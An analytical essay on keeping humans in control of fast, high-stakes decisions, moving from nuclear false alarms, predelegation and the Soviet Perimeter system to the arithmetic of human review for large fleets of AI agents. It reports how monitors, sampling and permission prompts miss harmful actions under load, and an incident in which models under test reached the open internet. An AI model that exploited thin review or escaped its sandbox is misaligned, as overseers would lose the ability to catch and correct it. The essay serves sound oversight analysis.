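Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 95 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. So if the alarm goes off, the chance that an attack is under way is about 95 in 100,000, or 0.1%. As a formula:

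P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality stays silent, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 20,000. That sensor would miss 5% of real attacks, so fewer than 5 of the 95 attacks would remain, along with about 99,000 of the false alarms.

| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | One alarm | One alarm, second sensor silent | Both sensors give an alarm |
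|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 9% | 1 in 200 | 90% |

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is so low because of two things that the sensor giving the alarm doesn't supply. The first is the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm, which people in all four cases had to judge from what they knew about politics and war. The second is the cross-check, which people made by looking at a second sensor or phoning another command post. Petrov also asked how likely a real attack was to look like the one on his screen. If a first strike would almost never consist of five missiles, then a report of five missiles is evidence against a strike.

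A computer could apply the theorem if someone gave it a sensible prior and a separate source of data. In the Cold War systems, however, only people could notice when a computer reported something its own sensors had not detected. The calculation also depends on the second sensor being independent. If both sensors feed one faulty computer, the second reading doesn't change the probability of an attack.

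The bottom row is worrying despite the top one. Two simultaneous false alarms in a crisis would make a careful officer 90% sure that the attack was real, even if the officer reasoned correctly.

### Normal accidents or a reliable system

Scholars have long argued about whether such a coincidence is a realistic worry. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for one that follows from a system's complexity and tight coupling rather than from a single fault. In a complex system the parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that problems spread before anyone can step in. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear forces and interpreted the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents.

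The 1980 false alarm came from a safety check. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts filler messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so when a chip failed, they went out as warnings of an attack. NORAD's officers could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. The 1979 alarm also came from testing. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

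According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan complains that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape, fixed that, and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". Forden points out that the system failed in a new way only seven months after the first set of fixes. Sagan adds that the same alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. The projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

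Brown, by contrast, told Carter that the November alarm had been reassuring overall, because several separate paths for warning data had let people correct the mistake before it spread. In 1980 he said that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that human safeguards left no chance of any irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater agreed that "the total system worked properly", since people had caught the electronic errors. The Russian military said much the same about the 1995 incident, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

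The two sides largely agree about what happened, and both expect more false alarms. They disagree about how much the four peaceful endings prove, but four cases do not prove very much. If every serious false alarm had carried a one-in-five risk of nuclear war, four in a row would still have ended peacefully about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The thousands of routine signals do not make up for the small number of serious cases, because none of them put the officers under comparable strain.

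Brown's view does have support, though. The people at the warning posts used the cross-checks they had, usually within minutes, and did so again when the next failure took a different form. But this record is not enough to justify "no chance." The officers were never tested by two sensors agreeing during a crisis, and that was luck. It was also luck that the chip produced nonsense and that the sunlight appeared as only five missiles.

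### Maas's conclusion about military AI

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applied Perrow's idea to AI. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), he warned that technologies which spread rapidly across sectors, or must operate under competition, can upset rules that used to work. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. Two fairly hopeful ones were that norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The third was that many military uses of AI will remain vulnerable to normal accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are "largely inadequate".

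Whether Maas's conclusion follows depends on what a government promises when it gives the assurance. If it promises that a person in control will prevent accidents, Maas is right, and the nuclear record supports him, since the alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened while officers were in charge. But the same record counts against him if the government promises only that an accident will not turn into a catastrophe, because people contained all four alarms.

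A second reply is that Perrow's accidents need tight coupling, and designers have some control over that. Keeping a missile in its silo until crews act on an order loosens the coupling, and so does planning to wait for explosions before retaliating. Human control is more useful in a system like that than in one where a mistaken output becomes an action within seconds. This answers Maas only for AI systems designed with looser coupling, and his claim was about many military applications, not all of them. So a promise of human control is hard to assess without knowing how long a mistake takes to spread and what separate evidence the person will have.

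The AI that ranks sensor data in the nuclear command post passes the first part of that test, because no missile launches until a human orders it. It fails the second part if the officers can see only its ranking and not the sensor data. The company's 30,000 agents may fail both parts, because one agent can act on another's mistake before a reviewer has checked either one's work.

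## How predelegation and launch on warning weakened the rule

The officers who caught the false alarms had a few minutes to check the warnings and a working chain of command above them. American and Soviet planners spent much of the Cold War preparing for an attack that would leave them without time to check or a working chain of command. Their preparations changed who would decide to launch and when, while the American public kept hearing that only the president could order a nuclear attack.

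The oldest of these preparations is predelegation, in which a head of government authorises officers in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Feaver and Geers, in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, describe it as something a government "would much prefer not to do", since it means authorising military action without knowing when or how anyone will use the authority. Governments do it because some attacks may come too fast for them to decide at the time.

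### What Eisenhower authorised

In April 1956 President Eisenhower authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, at a time when war plans called for firing thousands of them at Soviet bombers. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. He did not approve instructions for carrying it out until late 1959, when they went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, the Atlantic Command and the European Command, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

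President Johnson renewed the instructions in March 1964 in "basically the same" form. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised them for him in the one-page *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which listed four emergencies.

| Emergency | What a commander could do | Did he have to try to reach the president? |
|---|---|---|
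| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers in flight | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Use them against the attackers at sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Retaliate with a strategic attack on the Soviet Union | Yes, with every effort |
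| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Use them against the attacking forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself | Yes, with "every effort consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Commanders had the most freedom in the air and at sea. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that deciding to use weapons that would hit only military forces was "a very much less serious matter".

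Eisenhower supervised the wording closely. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", as Burr (2001), an analyst at the National Security Archive, reports from the minutes. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Under the order to Strategic Air Command, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the commander's authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a successor. He could retaliate only after an approved procedure had confirmed that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred.

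The limits still left gaps. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, pointed out that a 1958 draft of the instructions counted one submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged as an "attack", a word the draft elsewhere reserved for a major assault that threatened the country's security. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country's submarine or aircraft might be responsible instead. Commanders defending forces abroad could also fire at attacking forces inside Soviet territory, which Lay thought might amount to retaliation. According to Bundy's 1964 account, the instructions ruled out such fire, so somebody had probably acted on Lay's warning.

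The text intentionally left one gap by not distinguishing between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas, apart from its references to missiles. If Soviet-led armies had overrun those forces in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first without an order from the president.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept, and what the public knew

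On the day before President Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). The same month, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called predelegation "not in the US interest" because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. In March 1964, however, McNamara recommended that President Johnson renew it.

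That autumn Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and advised him to correct it, but Johnson did not.

By 1968 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. On 14 October Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, told Johnson that they required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing, even if the attack was small, accidental or conventional. Clifford proposed letting commanders strike only one of the two countries, limit the strike, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's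 Meeting* (1968), Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow said of the old orders, "This was dangerous", and all the military chiefs agreed to the change. Johnson approved it the next day.

Bundy's 1964 page had named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation. Either he left China off the page or someone added it to the instructions later, so Johnson may not have known for years that his commanders would also retaliate against China on his authority.

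Authority may also have spread further down than any president intended. The 1957 authorisation allowed it to reach the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. A document that the National Security Archive obtained on appeal shows that in December 1958 Eisenhower said he did not want even an army commander to receive it without his specific approval. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on nuclear war plans for the Pentagon and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said in *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet. He said the fleet's commanders had then delegated it further. Communications failed for part of every day, so the condition for using the authority was regularly met in peacetime.

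In Ellsberg's most alarming example, a major at Kunsan in South Korea in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against Russia and China. This is one man's testimony, and the major may have misunderstood his orders. But when the radio is out, an officer's belief about his authority matters more than the orders the president signed.

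Ellsberg told reporters that story in November 1977 (*Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, The Press, New Zealand, 1977). Historians were writing about predelegation by 1983. The government released the first documents only in 1998 and the text of the instructions, with deletions, in 2001, more than forty years after Eisenhower approved them. Bruce Blair's research indicated that the practice continued at least into the late 1980s, and he later said that President Clinton had rolled it back around 1993. But in 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The present arrangement is secret.

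### Launch on warning and its time budget

Predelegation was mainly a plan for responding if the president was killed or could not be reached. Launch on warning is a plan to launch missiles after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads can land and destroy them.

The United States keeps about 400 long-range missiles in silos on the northern plains, and Russian planners know where the silos are. A warhead landing near a silo would destroy any missile still inside, so a president who wanted to use these missiles would have to launch them before the attacking warheads arrived. Submarines at sea create no such pressure, because an enemy cannot find them all. Former officials such as William Perry, a defence secretary under Clinton, have argued for scrapping the silo missiles for this reason. Defenders of the missiles reply that an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads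 on the silos, which makes an attack less attractive.

Blair's estimates of the launch sequence can be used to calculate how long a president would have to decide. That time is the missiles' flight time minus the time taken by every other step.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Submarine missile fired near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detect, assess and set up the call | −9 | −9 |
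| Brief the president | −1 | −1 |
| Confirm the president's identity and send the order | −3 | −3 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | −2 | −2 |
| All the missiles leave their silos | −5 | −5 |
| Margin before the first explosion | −3 | −3 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7** | **−8** |

Seven minutes is less than the ten that a full check of Petrov's warning system would have taken. The right-hand column leaves no time for a decision, and removing the margin and the five minutes for emptying the silos only brings the time left to zero. The column overstates the danger to the silos, since they are far inland and the missile would reach Washington first. But it shows why planners who worried about submarines ended up with predelegation, since the president might die before making a decision.

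Only two kinds of change give the president more time. The first is to shorten another line in the time budget. Software might cut detection and assessment from nine minutes to four, and some advocates of AI in warning systems hope for something like this. But duty officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in those nine minutes, so the president's extra time to deliberate would be taken from the people who filter the evidence. The second is to give up the requirement to launch before impact, which removes the deadline and all 13 minutes below the briefing in the budget.

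Neither the United States nor Russia has given up the option to launch on warning. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government stated that it can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can survive a first strike. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin updated in November 2024, lists reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The update added reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. By contrast, by Podvig's account, the Soviet plans of 1983 were to absorb an attack before retaliating.

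Both positions are consistent with a promise to keep a human in the loop, because the promise does not set a minimum time for the decision. A president who approves a launch seven minutes after a briefing is still in the loop.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners had the same fear of losing their leadership, so they built a machine called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the same outline of how it worked.

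1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. The rest of the time it does not look for an attack.
2. Sensors for radiation, earth tremors and air pressure then look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether communications with the leadership still work. If they do, the leaders keep the decision.
4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
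5. Those officers fire command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

People still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to fire the command rockets. Between those decisions, the machine determined whether an attack had happened and whether anyone senior was left to respond. Making those judgements was a large part of what the duty officers and generals did in the American system.

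Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no people in it and that the leadership rejected it, but some accounts still describe a fully automatic mode. It is also unclear how much choice the bunker officers had in practice. They would have been fairly junior, with no superior to consult and a system indicating that their government was dead, and nobody knows whether any of them would have refused. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, but Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

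Yarynich plausibly argued that a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he would have had minutes to choose between launching on a possible false alarm and risking never being able to launch. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter removed some human judgement from the end of the process but gave the leader more time to judge the first warning. It also required actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar track, so a false alarm like the one sunlight caused in 1983 could not have set it off by itself.

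### Why a state might want less human control

Besides saving time, reducing the human role in launch decisions might make nuclear threats more believable, an idea that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. A threat to start a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and the leader who made it can always back down. A leader who hands the launch to a computer can't back down as easily, so the threat might be more convincing. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

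In three survey experiments in Britain, participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other Russian AI launches automatically if warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the group reading the automated version also learned that the system was on. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked the troops anyway, and said whether they would support Britain making such an attack.

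| Participants | Design | Effect of automation on the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% when Putin decided |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each read one version, with milder wording | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
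| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | Each read both, in random order | No difference, at about 39% for both | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |

The results from the public support the theory that automation makes a threat more credible, but the results from MPs do not. MPs were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated, even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them.

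Because each MP saw both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. But if that explained the result, the MPs would probably also have raised their estimate of Russian nuclear use. A bigger weakness is that the scenario removed the hardest problem for a real government, convincing its enemies that the system exists and is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, concede that verification would be extremely difficult and that states would have an incentive to bluff. They also call their effects "meaningful but modest".

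Still, two findings should worry anyone who relies on the human-decision rule. In the first study, the public rated an accidental launch more than 13 points more likely under automation but did not become significantly more supportive of military spending. On this evidence, a state that automated would scare its opponents without provoking much extra rearmament. A higher risk of accident may also help the state making the threat, because it gives the other side another reason to back down.

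### The argument for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own version of the Soviet system. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones are shrinking the time between warning and impact. An enemy might then destroy the American command system before a president could respond, or pressure a president into a bad decision. They expected an automated system with responses chosen in advance to guarantee retaliation, and believed that an enemy who knew this would not attack.

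General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, rejected the proposal when asked about it, although he favoured AI almost everywhere else in the military. Critics have several reasons to reject it. Automated systems fail, and Schwartz and Horowitz point to the flight-control software that contributed to fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning system would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from. Hackers might trigger or disable the system. An error could also spread before anyone had time to notice, as in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, and a nuclear strike, unlike that crash, could not be reversed.

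The dispute is about whether retaliation has to be fast. Lowther and McGiffin are right that a shorter warning time makes it more likely that the president dies or cannot communicate. But the submarines would probably survive, and they can fire hours later if somebody with authority is alive to order it. More survivable communications and a clear line of succession would make that possible while leaving the decision with a person. A machine adds speed, which matters mainly for saving the silo missiles. An American system that fired on warning data to save them would also be more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for explosions.

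### How the decision moves

In all these cases delay had become dangerous, and the human decision was made earlier, passed down the chain of command, or reduced to a confirmation.

| Change | Nuclear example | What the person deciding loses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Eisenhower signs an authorisation in 1957 for attacks that have not happened | Evidence about the actual attack |
| Down | A regional commander, or an officer in Perimeter's bunker, decides in place of the leader | The wider picture, and answerability to the public |
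| To a confirmation | A president has seven minutes and a short list of prepared strikes | Time, and a real alternative |

Perimeter combined these changes. It moved part of the decision earlier, to the official who switched it on, and part of it down to the crew in the bunker, who may have done little more than confirm it.

Shrinking the decision is the hardest change to see from outside, because the right person still decides at the right moment. The way the options are presented may determine what that person chooses. According to *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Arithmetic of Compassion's commentary on research into decision-making, many people choose not to launch when the list explicitly includes that option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't. Those were ordinary people in an experiment, and a president can always ask for an option that isn't listed.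 But General Butler described the same problem when he complained that the American procedure drove the president towards launching.

None of these changes breaks a rule that a human must decide, so officials could repeat the rule for decades while it weakened, and Johnson could make his claim in Seattle without an obvious contradiction. Whether the rule still protects anyone depends on when the person decides, how senior they are and what they could do other than agree.

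Governments have sometimes reversed the weakening of the rule. In 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon unusable until the right code is entered, for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. An officer there would then need the code even if he believed he had the authority to act alone. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, nuclear states shift "back and forth" between delegating control and holding on to it. They tend to delegate when they fear that they will be unable to retaliate. Kennedy's locks also created a risk that a commander cut off from Washington would be left with weapons he could not use.

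In a command post where AI ranks sensor data, the most likely change is shrinking, because officers with less time will approve the ranking instead of judging the evidence. A company with 30,000 agents will probably see all three changes, because managers who cannot keep up will approve whole categories of action in advance, pass approvals to junior staff and approve the rest with little review.

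### Did predelegation keep decisions human and bounded?

Predelegation can reasonably be defended. Eisenhower's instructions gave launch authority to a small number of senior officers, never to a machine, for a short list of emergencies and only until they could reach the president. The instructions distinguished a fight over a garrison abroad from a war on Soviet territory, and National Security Archive analysts conclude that presidents wanted them partly to reduce the danger of an all-out exchange. An enemy who suspected the arrangement had nothing to gain by killing the president first. No commander ever used the authority, even during the Berlin and Cuban crises.

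Most of this is true, and it makes predelegation much better than an automatic launch. A commander can doubt a report, which McNamara hoped for in one year and feared in another. A commander can also call off bombers before they arrive. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* ordered the Atlantic Command to alert its bomber crews that they might be called off.

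The claim that nobody misused the authority is weaker evidence than it seems. No attack on the United States or on major American forces ever met the conditions for using it, so the system was never tested in the situation it was built for. A commander in that situation would have lost contact with Washington and might have had only one report of an explosion. McNamara objected that such a commander could not tell an accident from a war.

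The claim that the delegation was bounded is the more doubtful half of the defence. Eisenhower took care over the limits, which were real, but the people who wrote them could not foresee the circumstances in which someone would apply them. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, asks why nobody removed the automatic attack on China earlier, given that the main war plan had allowed a president to spare individual countries since the early 1960s. There is no public answer. Limits set in advance, including limits on AI, are reliable only if people keep checking them against current circumstances. Secrecy meant that very few people could check these limits, and the one-page summary that Johnson received in 1964 did not mention China.

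## Number and speed of AI decisions against human review

Nuclear command ran short of time even though its duty officers held only about seven warning conferences a day. If each of the company's 30,000 agents takes one important action an hour, together they take more than eight every second. The first enabling conditions to check for an AI system are therefore few decisions and enough time to review them, and simple arithmetic is enough to check both.

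### How many reviewers the rule needs

The count starts with consequential actions per hour, meaning actions that would cause a real loss if they were wrong, such as a payment, a message to a customer or a change to live software. The next number is the honest review time, which a competent person needs to see what the action would do, look at the evidence and be able to refuse. A company can measure it by planting bad actions among good ones and timing how long reviewers take to find them. Then:

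reviewers at any moment = consequential actions per hour × review time in hours

If each review takes two minutes, the fleet needs 30,000 × 2/60 = 1,000 people reviewing at every moment. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so the company would need about 4,200 staff. That is a minimum, because it leaves out holidays and assumes that actions arrive evenly. If each agent takes one consequential action a minute, the company would need 60,000 people reviewing at once and about 252,000 staff. Two minutes is enough to check a refund against an order, but not to read a long change to a program.

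Dividing the reviewers' total working time by the number of AI actions gives the average time available to review each one, which can help check a company's claim that a person approves everything. With 50 reviewers on duty and 30,000 actions an hour, each action gets an average of six seconds.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those agents, each agent made about 45 an hour on average, and reviewing each decision for two minutes would have required about 45,000 people working at any one time. Many of the decisions were surely trivial, but nobody could have known which ones without looking at them.

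Anthropic uses an automated monitor that checks every AI action before it runs, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. It passes about 50 cases a week to people. Raj gives the same figures in *AI is now building AI*.

### What a random sample catches

Few companies would hire 4,200 reviewers, so an obvious compromise is to check a sample. Suppose a fleet takes a million consequential actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or ten a day. Reviewers check a random 1% of the actions before they take effect, and recognise 90% of the harmful ones they see. They stop 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.09 harmful actions a day, or about one every eleven days, while about 110 others get through in the same period. The 10,000 daily reviews still need about 58 full-time staff.

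Reviewing a sample works much better for common faults. If a bad software update made one action in a hundred harmful, the same reviewers would find about 90 on the first day, and the company could switch the agents off. A sample also gives a poor estimate of how often rare harms occur. Reviewers would expect to find 2.7 harmful actions in a month, but by chance they would find five or more in about one month out of seven, so a manager who saw five could not tell whether the agents had become twice as dangerous.

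Checking every record afterwards avoids this problem, but it is expensive and slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. Anthropic's software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company used its own models to work out what had happened. Spending two minutes on each flagged transcript would have taken one person about 150 years of full-time work. Even with the software, Anthropic took until August to find an incident that had happened in January.

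### What people do under load

The 90% in the sampling example was generous. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a command is dangerous.

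Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, and about 5% refused it after answering 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

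Anthropic was arguing for its own product, a classifier it wanted to use in place of the permission requests. The testers were also not working on their own code, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them, and an engineer with a live customer database might be more careful. But the testers' lack of motive was the same throughout the drop from 17% to 5%, which is the part of the result that is relevant to the number of decisions.

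The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. Adding human review after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to about 89.6%.

In the sampling example, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean stopping one harmful action about every 73 days instead of every eleven.

People are more careful about some questions than others. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is a single question about something the user cares about, whereas a permission request might be the sixtieth that afternoon. Similarly, Anthropic's economic researchers found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a coding session but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't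 measure safety checking, but it does suggest that users who approve commands with little scrutiny can still disagree with the AI.

Many users have also stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that approve commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. The agents then act on authority given before the circumstances arose, like the authority Eisenhower gave his commanders.

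According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would put a human on the loop instead of in it. That is probably true of some of them, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much. People who interrupt for those reasons are mostly trying to get the work done properly, and might not notice a dangerous command in time.

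Software firms face the same problem with finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per developer had risen 2.09-fold. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before adding them.

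| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but the total number of changes tripled, so they commented on more changes than before. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra changes mainly by approving twice as many without comment.

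This did no obvious harm to the firm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence against worrying about review capacity, at least for ordinary software. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, in which case something other than human review kept the firm safe.

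### Target lists

Armies have faced the same problem with much higher stakes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in one day. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that another system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the officers knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

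The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but they can estimate the staff each version would require. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one officer. Reviewing each for an hour, over six weeks, would take about 37 analysts on duty at all times, or about 150 in total. A large army could probably find 150 analysts. If Abraham's sources are right, then, the number of targets did not by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds, and commanders wanted targets faster than careful analysts would have supplied them.

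Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a US Army corps that aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With AI tools, about 20 people did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 split the 1,000 decisions among themselves, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The corps may never have sustained that pace in combat.

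### When no review is quick enough

Spending more money can fix a shortage of reviewers, but it can't cut a single review from two minutes to two milliseconds. Some actions are useless unless they happen before a person could read about them.

Many decisions in cyber defence are needed faster than a person can review them. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread between database servers without anyone clicking on anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. A two-minute review is long enough for 14 doublings at the initial rate, so the first infected machine could have led to about 16,000 more while a reviewer considered whether to disconnect it.

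Defenders therefore write a rule in advance that lets software cut a computer off from the network when the computer behaves in certain ways, and a person reviews the case later. This is predelegation to a machine, which Eisenhower never allowed, but a mistake here does less harm. Someone whose laptop is disconnected by mistake loses an hour, and the reviewer can reconnect it.

Fast defences can do damage faster than anyone can correct it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protective software, which crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed.

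The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception for attacks that come too fast or in too large a number for a person to approve each shot. It lets weapons that a person only supervises, such as a ship's anti-missile guns, defend crewed ships and bases against these "time-critical or saturation attacks". The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be too slow to stop a machine, and exchanges now halt trading automatically for a similar reason.

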